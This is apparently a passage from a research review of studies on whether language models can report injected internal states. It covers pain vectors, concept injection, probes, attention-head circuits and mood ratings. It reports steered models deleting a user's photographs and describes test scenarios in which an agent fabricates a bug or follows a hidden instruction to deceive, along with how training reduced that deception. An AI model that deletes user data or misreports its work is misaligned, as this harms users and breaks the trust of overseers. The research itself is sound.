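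The larger Qwen model never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials, with or without its adapter. Without the adapter, it reported no change all 17,640 times, regardless of what, if anything, Ferrara had injected.

### The information reaches the point where the answer forms

The injected state was still present just before the model answered, so the failure is not due to the state fading. At the last token before the report, a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. Its accuracy was 58–77% on activations from the text-only condition, so the altered words alone cannot explain the higher accuracy.

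Ferrara also tested whether a report in this format could convey the state at all, by training an adapter on 80 tasks to name the injected condition. Every transcript contained the model's unsteered answer, so the text was the same whether or not Ferrara had injected anything, and the model could identify the right label only from its activations. On 40 new tasks, the smaller models named the condition correctly every time, even when the question was worded differently than in training. Without this training, they never named any of the three emotions on the same transcripts.

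### Deleting photographs

In another experiment, Ferrara repeated part of the button task to see whether the direction affected the models' choices. One button deleted the user's photographs, and the other either turned on a desk lamp or did nothing. The results below are for the models without adapters.

| Model | Other button | No vector | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
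| Qwen2.5-32B | Turns on a lamp | 0% | 80% | 29% | 3% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Does nothing | 0% | 56% | 56% | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Turns on a lamp | 2% | 44% | 20% | 1% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Does nothing | 3% | 50% | 39% | 6% | 24% |

With its adapter, the larger model deleted the photographs instead of turning on the lamp in 83% of trials under the pain direction and 16% under the sadness direction. The effect is therefore largely specific to pain when the alternative is a harmless action. It is much less specific when the alternative does nothing, and the results for random directions suggest that general disruption causes part of the effect, especially in the smaller model.

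In a related version of the task, the harmful button promised to relieve the model's pain. With the pain vector applied, the larger model without its adapter made 373 harmful choices and named pain after none of them. The button descriptions mentioned pain, so the word was already in the transcript. The smaller model without its adapter named pain after 15.2% of its harmful choices when it had only this text, but the share fell to 5.8% when Ferrara applied the vector again over the transcript.

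### Is there no route from the state to words?

These models may have no computation that connects the injected state to the words for it. The trained adapter makes the connection with only a modest change to the model's weights, but this does not show that the connection existed before, because the training could have created it.

Ferrara trained adapters on six injected directions, including pain, fear, joy and the topic of the ocean, and tested them on five others. On new tasks, both Llama and Qwen named the trained directions every time. When the question was worded as in training, Llama never named the untrained ones, while Qwen did so in at most 6% of trials and called sadness "pain" every time.

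If training had produced a general ability to report internal states, it should have improved reports of the new states too. However, training rewarded only six answers, none of which were labels for the new states, so it could have restricted a more general ability to those six.

Some injected states affect the probabilities of their own labels. At the highest strength, injecting calm into Qwen2.5-7B raised the probability of the "calm" option more than that of any of the ten other options in 55% of tasks, compared with the 9% expected if the ranking were random. Joy and the ocean had smaller effects. Pain and sadness never met Ferrara's criterion for such an effect, and neither did any state in Llama.

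### Did training suppress the report?

Chat models often learn to say that they have no feelings, which could prevent an accurate answer. The adapters from Tagliabue and colleagues provide a direct test. Under one wording of the question, Qwen2.5-7B with its adapter stopped saying that nothing had changed and instead reported a pattern with no emotional character in 90–96% of trials, including the sham runs. It still never named pain. Removing the denial changed the model's default answer without making it more informative.

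Ferrara also removed the option of answering "nothing" and made the smaller models choose between pain and one other state. The vector did not move these choices towards pain either, so a habit of denial that affects only the final choice of words probably does not explain the results.

Training could still suppress the information earlier in the network, for example through a circuit that answers "no" by default. All the models in these experiments had received instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Repeating the experiments on versions of the models from before that tuning would test this explanation more directly.

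### Does the direction mean "pain"?

The models' writing gives a reason to doubt the "pain" label. Ferrara had Llama complete ten neutral prompts ending in "I feel:" while steering it along various directions at various strengths. None of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. At one of the higher strengths of the pain direction, all ten completions contained words such as "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless", sometimes in lists of options that the model had written.

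If the injected state is closer to worthlessness than to pain, "pain" would be the wrong answer, and none of the five options would fit well. This could explain why the models failed to name the state, but not why they failed to say that anything had changed, which Ferrara scored separately. Only one of the 108 conditions showed a clear difference on that measure. In that condition, Llama reported a change with the injection but not from the text alone in 8 of 120 trials, and no trial showed the reverse.

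Another objection, from the creator of a modified Qwen model, is that the direction represents only the topic of pain, regardless of who is in pain. Ferrara found that first-person pain sentences scored about twice as high as third-person ones, which a pure topic signal would not explain. Insults and threats aimed at the assistant also raised the score, but in most later layers the same words raised it more when aimed at a coworker or the user. The direction carries some information about whose pain a sentence describes, but the evidence that it specifically represents harm to the model is mixed.

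Alternatively, the direction may weaken harm avoidance without creating anything like pain, as the interpretation by Tagliabue and colleagues allows. An accurate report would then be closer to "I am less inclined to avoid harm", and the model would not be wrong to leave out pain.

### Is the intervention too artificial?

Injection never happens in ordinary use, so training does little to teach a model to report it. Sham runs and random directions don't address this objection, because a sham run has no injected state to report and a random vector is at least as artificial as the pain direction.

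Ferrara tested one version of the objection. In the main experiment, the models read a steered conversation but wrote their reports without steering. Keeping the vector on throughout the question and the report made little difference at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used. The models named pain in at most 1.9% of these reports.

At a higher steering strength, the models often stopped answering the question and wrote prose in the tone of the injected emotion. Llama named pain in 38% of its reports about itself, but also in 38% of its judgements of someone else's neutral passage. The steering had affected everything it wrote, so its answers about itself gave no additional information. For fear, the two rates sometimes differed. Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37% of its reports about itself and 7.5% of its judgements of the other passage.

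The result may also depend on the layer where researchers inject the vector. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model without chat training, which sentence they had altered. It answered correctly in 89.6% of trials when they added the vector at layer 0, but in only 37.7% at layer 6. Guessing would give 11.1%. Testing only at layer 6 would therefore have underestimated the model's ability.

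Ferrara tried injecting at an earlier and a later layer in the two smaller models without adapters. Injecting at the earlier layer moved some two-way choices towards sadness, joy and the ocean, but none towards pain. The failure to report pain is therefore not limited to a single layer, though most layers remain untested.

Researchers could avoid injection by provoking the state with text, such as insults, but the model could then infer the right answer from the insults. The line-length experiment has neither problem, because the prompt doesn't state the count and nobody injected it. But the model can report the count when asked, so the experiment cannot explain why these models fail to report pain.

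### What silence is evidence for

Suppose a model says that nothing has changed, and someone wants to know whether the state is absent. The answer should shift their estimate according to how much more likely it is when the state is absent than when it is present:

odds of the state after the denial = odds before × P(denial | state) / P(denial | no state)

If a model reported the state 90% of the time when it was present and always denied it otherwise, a denial would be a tenth as likely with the state present as with it absent. A denial would then lower even odds that the state was present to 1 to 10, so it would be strong evidence of absence. The unadapted Qwen2.5-32B denied any change in every trial, with or without the vector. The probability of a denial is therefore about 1 in both cases, and the model's denials, however many, leave the odds unchanged.

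This does not mean that a model which denies being in pain is secretly in pain, or even make that more likely. A successful probe is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Rubin and colleagues fitted a probe to OLMo 3 32B with random weights, before any training. The probe picked out the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. An injected vector can therefore leave a detectable trace in an untrained network, so decoding the trace does not show that the model has a state it could recognise or describe.

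Before researchers can treat a model's denial as evidence that a state is absent, they need to know how often the model reports that state when it is present. After Ferrara's training, Llama named injected pain in every test, so an answer of "nothing" would be good evidence that the pain direction was not active. But the version trained on six directions answered "nothing" every time Ferrara injected calm, which was not one of the six.

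## How the question changes the state it asks about

A question to a model is new input. Suppose a user has spent five turns planning a house move with a model and then asks, "How happy are you right now?" The model computes new activations for every token of that question, and the first word of its answer comes from the activations at the end of the question. The activations from the earlier turns don't change. The answer therefore comes from a later state that the question helped produce.

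In simplified form,

later state = f(earlier state, question)

report = g(later state)

The effect of the earlier state on the report is the product of two rates. If the later state changes by 0.1 for each unit of change in the earlier state, and the report changes by 2 points for each unit of change in the later state, then a one-unit change in the earlier state changes the report by 0.2 points. If the first rate is zero, the report doesn't depend on the earlier state, however closely it follows the later one.

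*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires an introspective report to be grounded, but a report can be grounded in the model's state during the question without being grounded in its state before the question. "Right now" arguably refers to the state during the question, but a user who wants to know how the model was doing while it helped with a move is interested in the earlier state.

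### Rating happiness from 0 to 9

Martorell and Bianchi measured how much a model's state before a question about it differs from its state when it is about to answer. They used eight open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. After each reply, they copied the conversation and added one question to the copy, asking the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was and to output only a number. They used probes for the same four qualities to score the model twice, once for the reply before the question and once just before the model answered.

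Any new message changes a model's activations, so the researchers needed a baseline. They used the point just before the model's next ordinary reply, in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating. They then calculated

displacement = (average score after the question − average baseline score) / standard deviation of the baseline scores

The median size of the displacement was 3.1 standard deviations. After the question, models scored as less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive. Asking how long the last response was had almost the same effect as asking about feelings.

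| Probe | Displacement after its own question | Displacement after the length question | Rating's association with the probe before the question | Rating's association with the probe after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | −2.8 | −2.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interested | −5.3 | −5.2 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focused | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsive | +3.0 | +2.7 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

These are averages over the eight models. An association of 0.33 means that when the probe's score rises by one standard deviation, the rating rises by 0.33 of its own standard deviation.

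The length question has the same effect, so the displacement has little to do with being asked about feelings. It may come from the single-digit answer format. To build the interest probe, the researchers contrasted interested replies with bored ones, and their instruction for boredom included "Keep responses minimal". A single digit is a minimal response, so a model about to write one may score as bored for that reason alone. This would also explain why interest shifted the most. Martorell and Bianchi accept that the score at this point may mix the model's affective state with the rating it is about to give.

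The question shifted the scores and also removed most of their ordering across conversations. Scores at the start of one ordinary reply had correlations of 0.41 to 0.58 with scores at the start of the next, depending on the quality. Scores just after the question had correlations of 0.00 to 0.17 with those same next-reply scores. Lowering every score by exactly three standard deviations would have done little harm, because the conversation with the highest happiness score would still rank first.

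The ratings mainly followed the scores from after the question. Across all 32 combinations of model and quality, the score from before the question explained an average of 1.0% of the variance in ratings, and the score from after it explained 8.4%. Among only the combinations where the association was positive and statistically significant, the averages were 2.0% (13 combinations) and 13.6% (19 combinations).

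Two checks support this comparison. First, the score before the question was about as weakly associated with the ratings when taken from a single token at the start of the reply as when averaged over the whole reply. This matters because the score after the question comes from one token, which could have favoured it. Second, the happiness rating was much less associated with the happiness score after the length question (0.07) than after the happiness question (0.33), so the two questions leave the model in different states. The digit the model is about to write could account for part of that difference.

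An earlier version of the study was more encouraging. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) reported that the score from before the question explained up to about 93% of the variance in ratings from Llama 3.1 8B. The later version has 100 conversations per model instead of 40, and its main analysis removes trends within each conversation. The ratings and the scores often trend in opposite directions. Between the first turn and the tenth, the happiness rating rose by 0.7 points on average while the happiness score of the replies fell by 0.63 standard deviations. With the trends left in, 7 of the 32 associations were significantly positive and 11 were significantly negative. A developer who used the ratings to track a model's mood through a conversation could get the direction of change wrong.

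### What first-token probabilities remove

The rating in these results is not the digit a user would see. Martorell and Bianchi calculated it from the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer:

rating = Σ i · p(i), summing over the digits i from 0 to 9

If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "5" and 0.2 to "7", its calculated rating is (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 7) = 4.9. In one conversation about moving house, Llama 3.1 8B answered "5" and its calculated rating was 5.29.

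Calculating the rating removes the random draw that picks a digit. It also prevents the first words of a longer report from influencing the rest, because the researchers take the rating before the model writes anything. Always using the most probable digit would avoid the random draw too, but models then give the same few answers almost every time. For happiness, the calculated rating had a correlation of 0.44 with the probe reading after the question, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for a sampled one.

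Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, does not remove the effect of the question, because the model has already read all of it. It also does not remove any tendency to prefer certain digits for certain questions. The average can also hide disagreement between ratings, since a model that gives equal probability to 0 and 9 gets a 4.5, the same as one that gives equal probability to 4 and 5.

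### Steering before and after the question

The ratings could follow the conversation's text without depending on the probed states. To test this, Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along each probe's direction throughout the conversation, the question and the start of the answer. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. Going from negative to positive steering changed the happiness rating by 2.1 points on average and the others by about one point.

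Some of this effect may be general disruption. The researchers tried 20 random directions for each quality in the two smallest Llama models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe direction moved the rating more than every random direction for interest, focus and impulsivity, but not for happiness. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it did so only for happiness.

Steering the model both before and during the question also can't show which of the two states matters, so the researchers steered each part separately in the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

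| Rating | Steering throughout | Only before the question | Only from the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interested | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focused | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsive | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

The numbers are changes in the rating, in points. For three of the four qualities, steering before the question had almost no effect. Steering only the reply just before the question moved the probe's score for that reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations, but changed no rating by more than 0.05 points. The model could have used those altered activations through attention, but apparently it didn't. The rating is grounded in the state during the question and, for most qualities, not in the state before it, which is probably the one the user wanted to know about.

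Focus is a partial exception, because steering the whole earlier conversation produced 29% of the full effect. This test used one small model, and larger ones may retain more. The association between the rating and the score after the question also rose from 0.14 at the first turn to 0.30 in the last four, which would not happen if the question erased everything before it.

Reports on other subjects may better reflect the model's state before the question. Martorell and Bianchi contrast their results with work by Kumaran and colleagues on verbal confidence, a model's stated certainty about an answer. In that work, the model forms the relevant representation while generating the answer and retains it until someone asks. Confidence bears directly on the task, which may be why the model retains it, whereas a conversation about moving house doesn't require the model to keep a record of its mood.

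### Ratings that follow several states at once

Even after the question, a rating often has little to do with the particular quality it names. The rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own quality in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected from random matching. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the happiness probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. Similarity between the probes explained at most 11% of the variation in these cross-associations.

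Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. The association between these ratings and the models' ratings of themselves ranged from 0.27 to 0.38. For focus, a model's self-rating was closer to its rating of the user than to its rating of "the assistant", the same model described in the third person. A general impression of how the conversation is going could produce all of these ratings.

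Larger models were somewhat better at separating themselves from the user, and the question shifted their scores slightly less. But their ratings were no more closely associated with the state before the question than smaller models' ratings were, at least up to 27 billion parameters.

### When the question comes first

A question can change how the model processes a passage if it comes before the passage, but not if it comes after. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two questions, followed by the same short passage. One question asked for the next word, and the other asked for a property of the text, such as the next word's part of speech.

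In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked the model for that word, it answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" appeared nowhere in the J-lens lists for the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lists at three positions in the passage. In another passage, the model had to continue in the past tense. The word "past" appeared in the lists when the researchers asked when the events took place, but not when they asked for a continuation.

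Four more examples, on British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone, followed the same pattern. The model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" whether or not the J-lens showed a label for the dialect. So it used the property under both questions, but only the question about the property brought the label into the J-space.

The question about parts of speech brings up grammar, which could load related words into the J-space. That alone would not explain why "adjective" appeared rather than another label, since the question didn't contain the answer. Six examples are a small set, but they suggest that a model asked to name a property was not necessarily representing the name beforehand. A model that was choosing an adjective may therefore be correct to answer "no" when asked whether it was thinking about adjectives.

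The experiment with the probe for verb tense also tested whether instructions change anything besides the label. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens. The output of a probe for Python code, again without its J-space component, barely changed, although real Python code changed it a lot. Results were similar for tense, part of speech and capitalisation. So prompt wording can change what a model is ready to output about a text without changing much of its representation of that text.

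Without measuring activations, it is harder to tell whether a model's internal state has changed or only its report. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), Szeider found that models' self-reports shifted when a tool was described as one that "clears internal buffers", even though their progress on the task was the same. The shift persisted in Gemini and Grok when they were instructed to ignore such language. Szeider considers two explanations. The models may have written whatever fitted the description, or the description may have changed their internal state, as a placebo can change a patient's, in which case the reports were accurate. Either way, the reports are poor evidence about progress on the task.

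### Training the answer to a question nobody asks

A question can also affect a model's state when it appears only in training. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks partly in terms of what it might say, teaching it what to say in a situation should change how it thinks there. They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

1. They took ten thousand tasks, let the model work on each one, and stopped it at a random turn.
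2. They added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the original model write a reflection, with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave) in the prompt.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection, without training it on any of the work that came before the question.

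The next two tests left out the question. In the first, the model took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. A user then asked for a progress summary. A grading model scored the summaries from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training reduced the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. In the second, a system prompt gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, and the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

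After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens before the model began its answer. In the first test, removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score back to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. In the second test, removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score to only 0.23 and also raised the original model's to 0.48. The new J-space content therefore accounts for most of the improvement in the first test and a smaller part in the second.

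Training on any text about honesty might have had some of this effect, so the question-and-reflection format may not be essential. If the finding extends to feelings, it complicates using self-reports in welfare assessments. A developer who trains a model to answer "How are you?" with contentment could also change the model's state in conversations where nobody asks. The answer and the state might then agree because the same training shaped both.

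### Verbal overshadowing in people

Describing something can also interfere with a person's memory of it. In a 1990 study, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. The people who had described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

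Later studies found a smaller effect, about 12% in a 2001 meta-analysis. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories using the original video and line-up. Participants spent five minutes either describing the robber in writing or, in the control group, listing countries and capitals. Those who wrote the description straight after the video, then did a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up, were only 4% less likely than the control group to identify him.

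This order was a mistake, which Alogna and colleagues noticed before they had analysed any results. One of the original experiments had put the unrelated task first. They reran the experiment in 22 of the laboratories with the crossword before the description, and the effect rose to 16%. The new order both delayed the description and brought it closer to the line-up, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

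Verbal overshadowing is only a loose parallel to what happens in models. Writing a description may alter a person's memory or how they search it, but a later question cannot alter a model's earlier activations. The model still has access to them, though it may fail to use them. Verbal overshadowing is also an effect of giving a description, while the displacement in the rating experiments occurs before the model answers. Martorell and Bianchi mention a closer human comparison, the finding that asking people to report an emotion can change their physiological response to it.

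### Can researchers avoid the displacement?

The most direct remedy is to read the state before asking. For example, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens while Claude was reading a message from a user who had taken a painkiller. At the words "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything, the lens showed "safe" for a dose of 1,000 mg and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for 8,000 mg. No question can have influenced this reading, but it isn't a self-report. It also requires access to the model's activations and has the usual limits of probes and lenses. It is mainly useful as a standard for checking self-reports.

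Asking in a separate copy of the conversation keeps the question and answer out of later turns and lets researchers ask the model several questions at exactly the same point. The model still has to process the question in the copy, so the question can still change the state there. Martorell and Bianchi used separate copies throughout, so the displacement of 3.1 standard deviations occurred despite this precaution.

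Asking about the earlier moment helped little. When the researchers asked how happy the model "felt while writing your last response", the rating's association with the earlier score was 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the original wording. For the other three qualities, the association rose by 0.03 to 0.05, to no more than 0.08. The new wording specifies an earlier time, but the model still has to retrieve information from that time, and these models mostly did not.

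Researchers can use neutral control questions to measure how much of a change comes from being asked anything at all. Without the control question about length, one might have concluded that asking models about their feelings makes them unhappy. Researchers can also subtract the average shift that a neutral question causes. This corrects the average score but cannot restore the ranking of the conversations, which a rating would need to convey.

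Even if a state persists after the question, it may not affect the answer. In Ferrara's pain experiments, the models failed to name the injected state even though a probe could still identify it just before they reported. The most informative check is therefore to change the state only at positions before the question and see whether the report changes. Martorell and Bianchi did this in a single model, with one wording for each rating and without letting the model reason before it answered. A model that first described what it had been doing in the earlier turns might draw more on its activations from those turns, although the new text could also shape the rating.

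## How an internal change becomes an answer

Steering a small Llama model before a question barely changed most of its mood ratings, and in Ferrara's experiments models almost never named an injected pain direction. In other experiments, models have reported changes to their activations even when nothing in the text revealed those changes. Researchers have begun to trace how such reports form inside the network.

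### Asking about an injected thought

Lindsey calls the basic method concept injection. To get a Claude model's vector for "dust", Lindsey took the model's activation after "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activation for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

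The vector stays on while the model answers, so it can push the model into writing the word for the injected concept. The model can then read its own text and conclude that something is wrong. With the vector for "amphitheaters", the model denied any injected thought, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", noticed the odd word and changed its answer. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming it, named the right concept and stayed coherent.

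Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the vector roughly two thirds of the way up the network. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which puts the underlying false-alarm rate below about 3%. In this set-up, a claim to detect a thought is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial is weak evidence against one because Opus 4.1 failed on most injected trials.

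In some failed trials, the vector affected the answer without the model detecting it. With "ocean" injected, one answer denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the model wrote about the concept instead of answering the question. The model detected abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" most often. Random vectors had to be much longer to be detected, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

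Perhaps the vector makes the model more likely to mention dust, and it says "yes" because that answer gives it an opening to do so. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention dust after either answer, but its detection rate was still 18%.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with the J-lens. They injected a vector for "lightning" on the user's turn, and the model reported it only when asked to. If the vector simply made the model output the word "lightning", the model would have done so whether or not it was asked.

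In another experiment, Lindsey did not tell the model about injections. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Unlike in the mood ratings, a state from before the question changed the report.

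### Ten positions and one output token

Lindsey's results depend on a second model to judge free-form answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, removes the judge and prevents the tested model from using its own text as a clue.

The prompt lists ten words with labels such as 0 to 9. The researchers either add a concept vector at one of the words or change nothing, and the text is identical in both cases. The model must give the label of the altered word or answer "none". The researchers count whichever of these eleven options scores highest at the first output position, before the model has written anything, as its answer.

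With h as the activation at the chosen word and v as a concept vector of length one, the injection is

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

The researchers set α to 3 for Qwen, 6 for Llama and 5 for Gemma, so the added vector was three to six times as long as the activation. They repeated the test with digits, letters and number words as labels, each both in order and shuffled.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Range over six label sets | Correct "none" without an injection |
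|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 44–65% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 27–72% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 39–84% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. These results come from favourable cases, because Zou and colleagues injected at the first or fourth layer, choosing the layer and strength that gave the highest accuracy. They also screened the vocabulary for the 300 concepts each model located best and tested that model on 100 of them.

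Zou and colleagues used two controls to rule out simpler explanations. When they replaced a listed word with the concept word and injected nothing, models named that position in only 1–11% of trials. When they injected random vectors of the same length, accuracy was 0.8% for Qwen, 6.7% for Llama and zero for Gemma, and the models named positions no more often than without an injection. They conclude that the models respond to what was injected, not to just any large disturbance.

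That conclusion may not extend beyond their set-up. They kept only the best concept vectors but did not screen the random ones, so the comparison favours concepts. There is also contrary evidence from Rubin and colleagues. OLMo 3 32B located injections with 89.6% accuracy in their tests, and half of those injections used random directions. Even if the model located every concept vector, it must have located at least 79% of the random ones.

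### Gate heads and router heads

An attention head computes one of the parallel attention sums in a layer. Zou and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads responsible for the answer. They ran the same prompt with and without an injection, then copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into the other at the last position of the prompt.

Zou and colleagues first looked for attention heads that affect whether the model reports any position, which they call gate heads. For each model, an optimisation procedure picked 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3–4% of the total, that together did most to produce a report. A second search picked 32 that did most to prevent one, and the two sets overlapped by about half.

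| Model | "None" after an injection | The same, with gate heads reset | Names a position without an injection | The same, with gate heads from an injected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

Resetting the gate heads to their values from the run without an injection made the models deny most injections. Giving the heads values from an injected run made the models report injections that had not happened.

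In a later layer, one or two router heads help select which position the model names. After an injection, these heads pay more attention to the token right after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, Qwen named that word in 63% of trials and Llama in 70%. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the different word in 36% of trials and the altered one in 28%.

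To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues took the gate heads' outputs from one run with an injection and the router heads' outputs from another, then placed both in a run without an injection. For example, the gate heads' outputs might come from a run with an injection at word 2 and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at word 7. The models' answers matched the injection position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in only 3–5%.

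Information about the location was not enough to produce a report. When the researchers reset the gate heads but supplied router outputs from an injected run, the models still answered "none" in 54–76% of trials. The gate heads therefore have a separate influence on whether the model reports the change. The two groups' roles overlap, though, because router outputs also had some effect on how often the models named any position.

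The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts better than others. A head's attention score for a position is

s = k · q / √d

where k is a vector computed at that position (the key), q is a vector computed at the position doing the attending (the query), and d is their number of dimensions. If an injection changes the key by Δk and leaves the query alone, the score changes by

Δs = Δk · q / √d

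This product depends on the size of the change and how well its direction matches the query. Zou and colleagues compared the concepts each model located well with those it located poorly. The main component of the key change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts, but its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. A large change can therefore have little effect on the answer if its direction doesn't match these heads' queries. The same could be true of the pain direction, though nobody has tested this.

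### A default answer of "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced answers to Lindsey's open question in Gemma 3 27B. They focused on the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. They studied it with transcoders, which are trained substitutes for an MLP that break its computation into many separate features.

Macar and colleagues found features that promote the answer "No". These gate features are most active when nobody has injected anything, and they weaken as an injection gets stronger. The researchers also found hundreds of thousands of features just after the injection layer, which they call evidence carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to interjections. Each contributes a little, and together they suppress the gate features. With less support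 for "No", the model can answer "Yes".

Interventions support this account. Resetting the gate features to their uninjected values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their injected values in runs without an injection produced claims of detection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activation of the most important gate feature.

The two kinds of gate work in opposite directions. The gate features in Gemma block a report unless an injection suppresses them, while Zou and colleagues' gate heads carry the injection's signal, which promotes a report. Macar and colleagues also found that no single attention head mattered much. The tasks may explain the difference. In the ten-position task, the altered word comes earlier in the prompt, so only attention can bring information about it to the last position. In Lindsey's procedure, the vector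 is also present at the last position, where an MLP can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues did not study the MLPs, so both accounts could be right about different parts of the process.

Macar and colleagues also asked when in training this ability appears, using public versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo claimed to detect thoughts 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. After DPO, the model claimed to detect thoughts 9.8 points more often with an injection than without one, and its false-alarm rate fell to about zero.

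The researchers trained the supervised version themselves in several ways to find out which part of DPO was responsible. Standard DPO gave a difference of +14.4 points. Training only on the preferred answers gave −13.5, and shuffling which answer counted as preferred gave +0.6. The comparison between answers therefore matters more than the answers themselves. No particular subject in the training data was necessary, and the researchers did not identify why comparing ordinary answers would have this effect.

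This is compatible with the results of Rubin and colleagues, whose version of OLMo 3 32B located injections well without any preference training. Their test always included an altered sentence and offered no option to answer "none". A model can learn in pretraining to say where a change is and still need preference training to learn to say "no" when there isn't one.

The information is present much earlier in training than the model can report it. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe could locate the altered sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's own answers were at chance. Even in untrained networks, a trace of the change persisted for at least 256 tokens after the list, with no question in the prompt. During training, the model mainly learns to turn this trace into an answer.

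Preference training may also make models too reluctant to report. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma that controls refusals of harmful requests. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector, added to the model's activations at all times, to encourage correct reports. On concepts not used in training, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. A low detection rate in an ordinary chat model can therefore understate what the model could report.

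### A signal that fades before the output

The final answer also may not show a difference that is visible a few layers earlier. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. They had written the first reply themselves, so it contained no clue. With the vector removed, the model could detect the injection only by using attention to access the activations stored from that exchange.

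They supplied the opening "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. It was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so almost every sampled answer would have been "no". But the logit lens showed a clear difference in earlier layers. It appeared at around layer 48 of 64 and was largest at layers 58–62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. Most of this difference disappeared in the last two or three layers.

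In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found the same pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They looked only at trials in which the models coherently denied an injection. In layers after the injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, then fell back near the output. Injection lowered this ratio on ordinary questions whose answer is "no", so the vectors were not simply making "yes" more likely.

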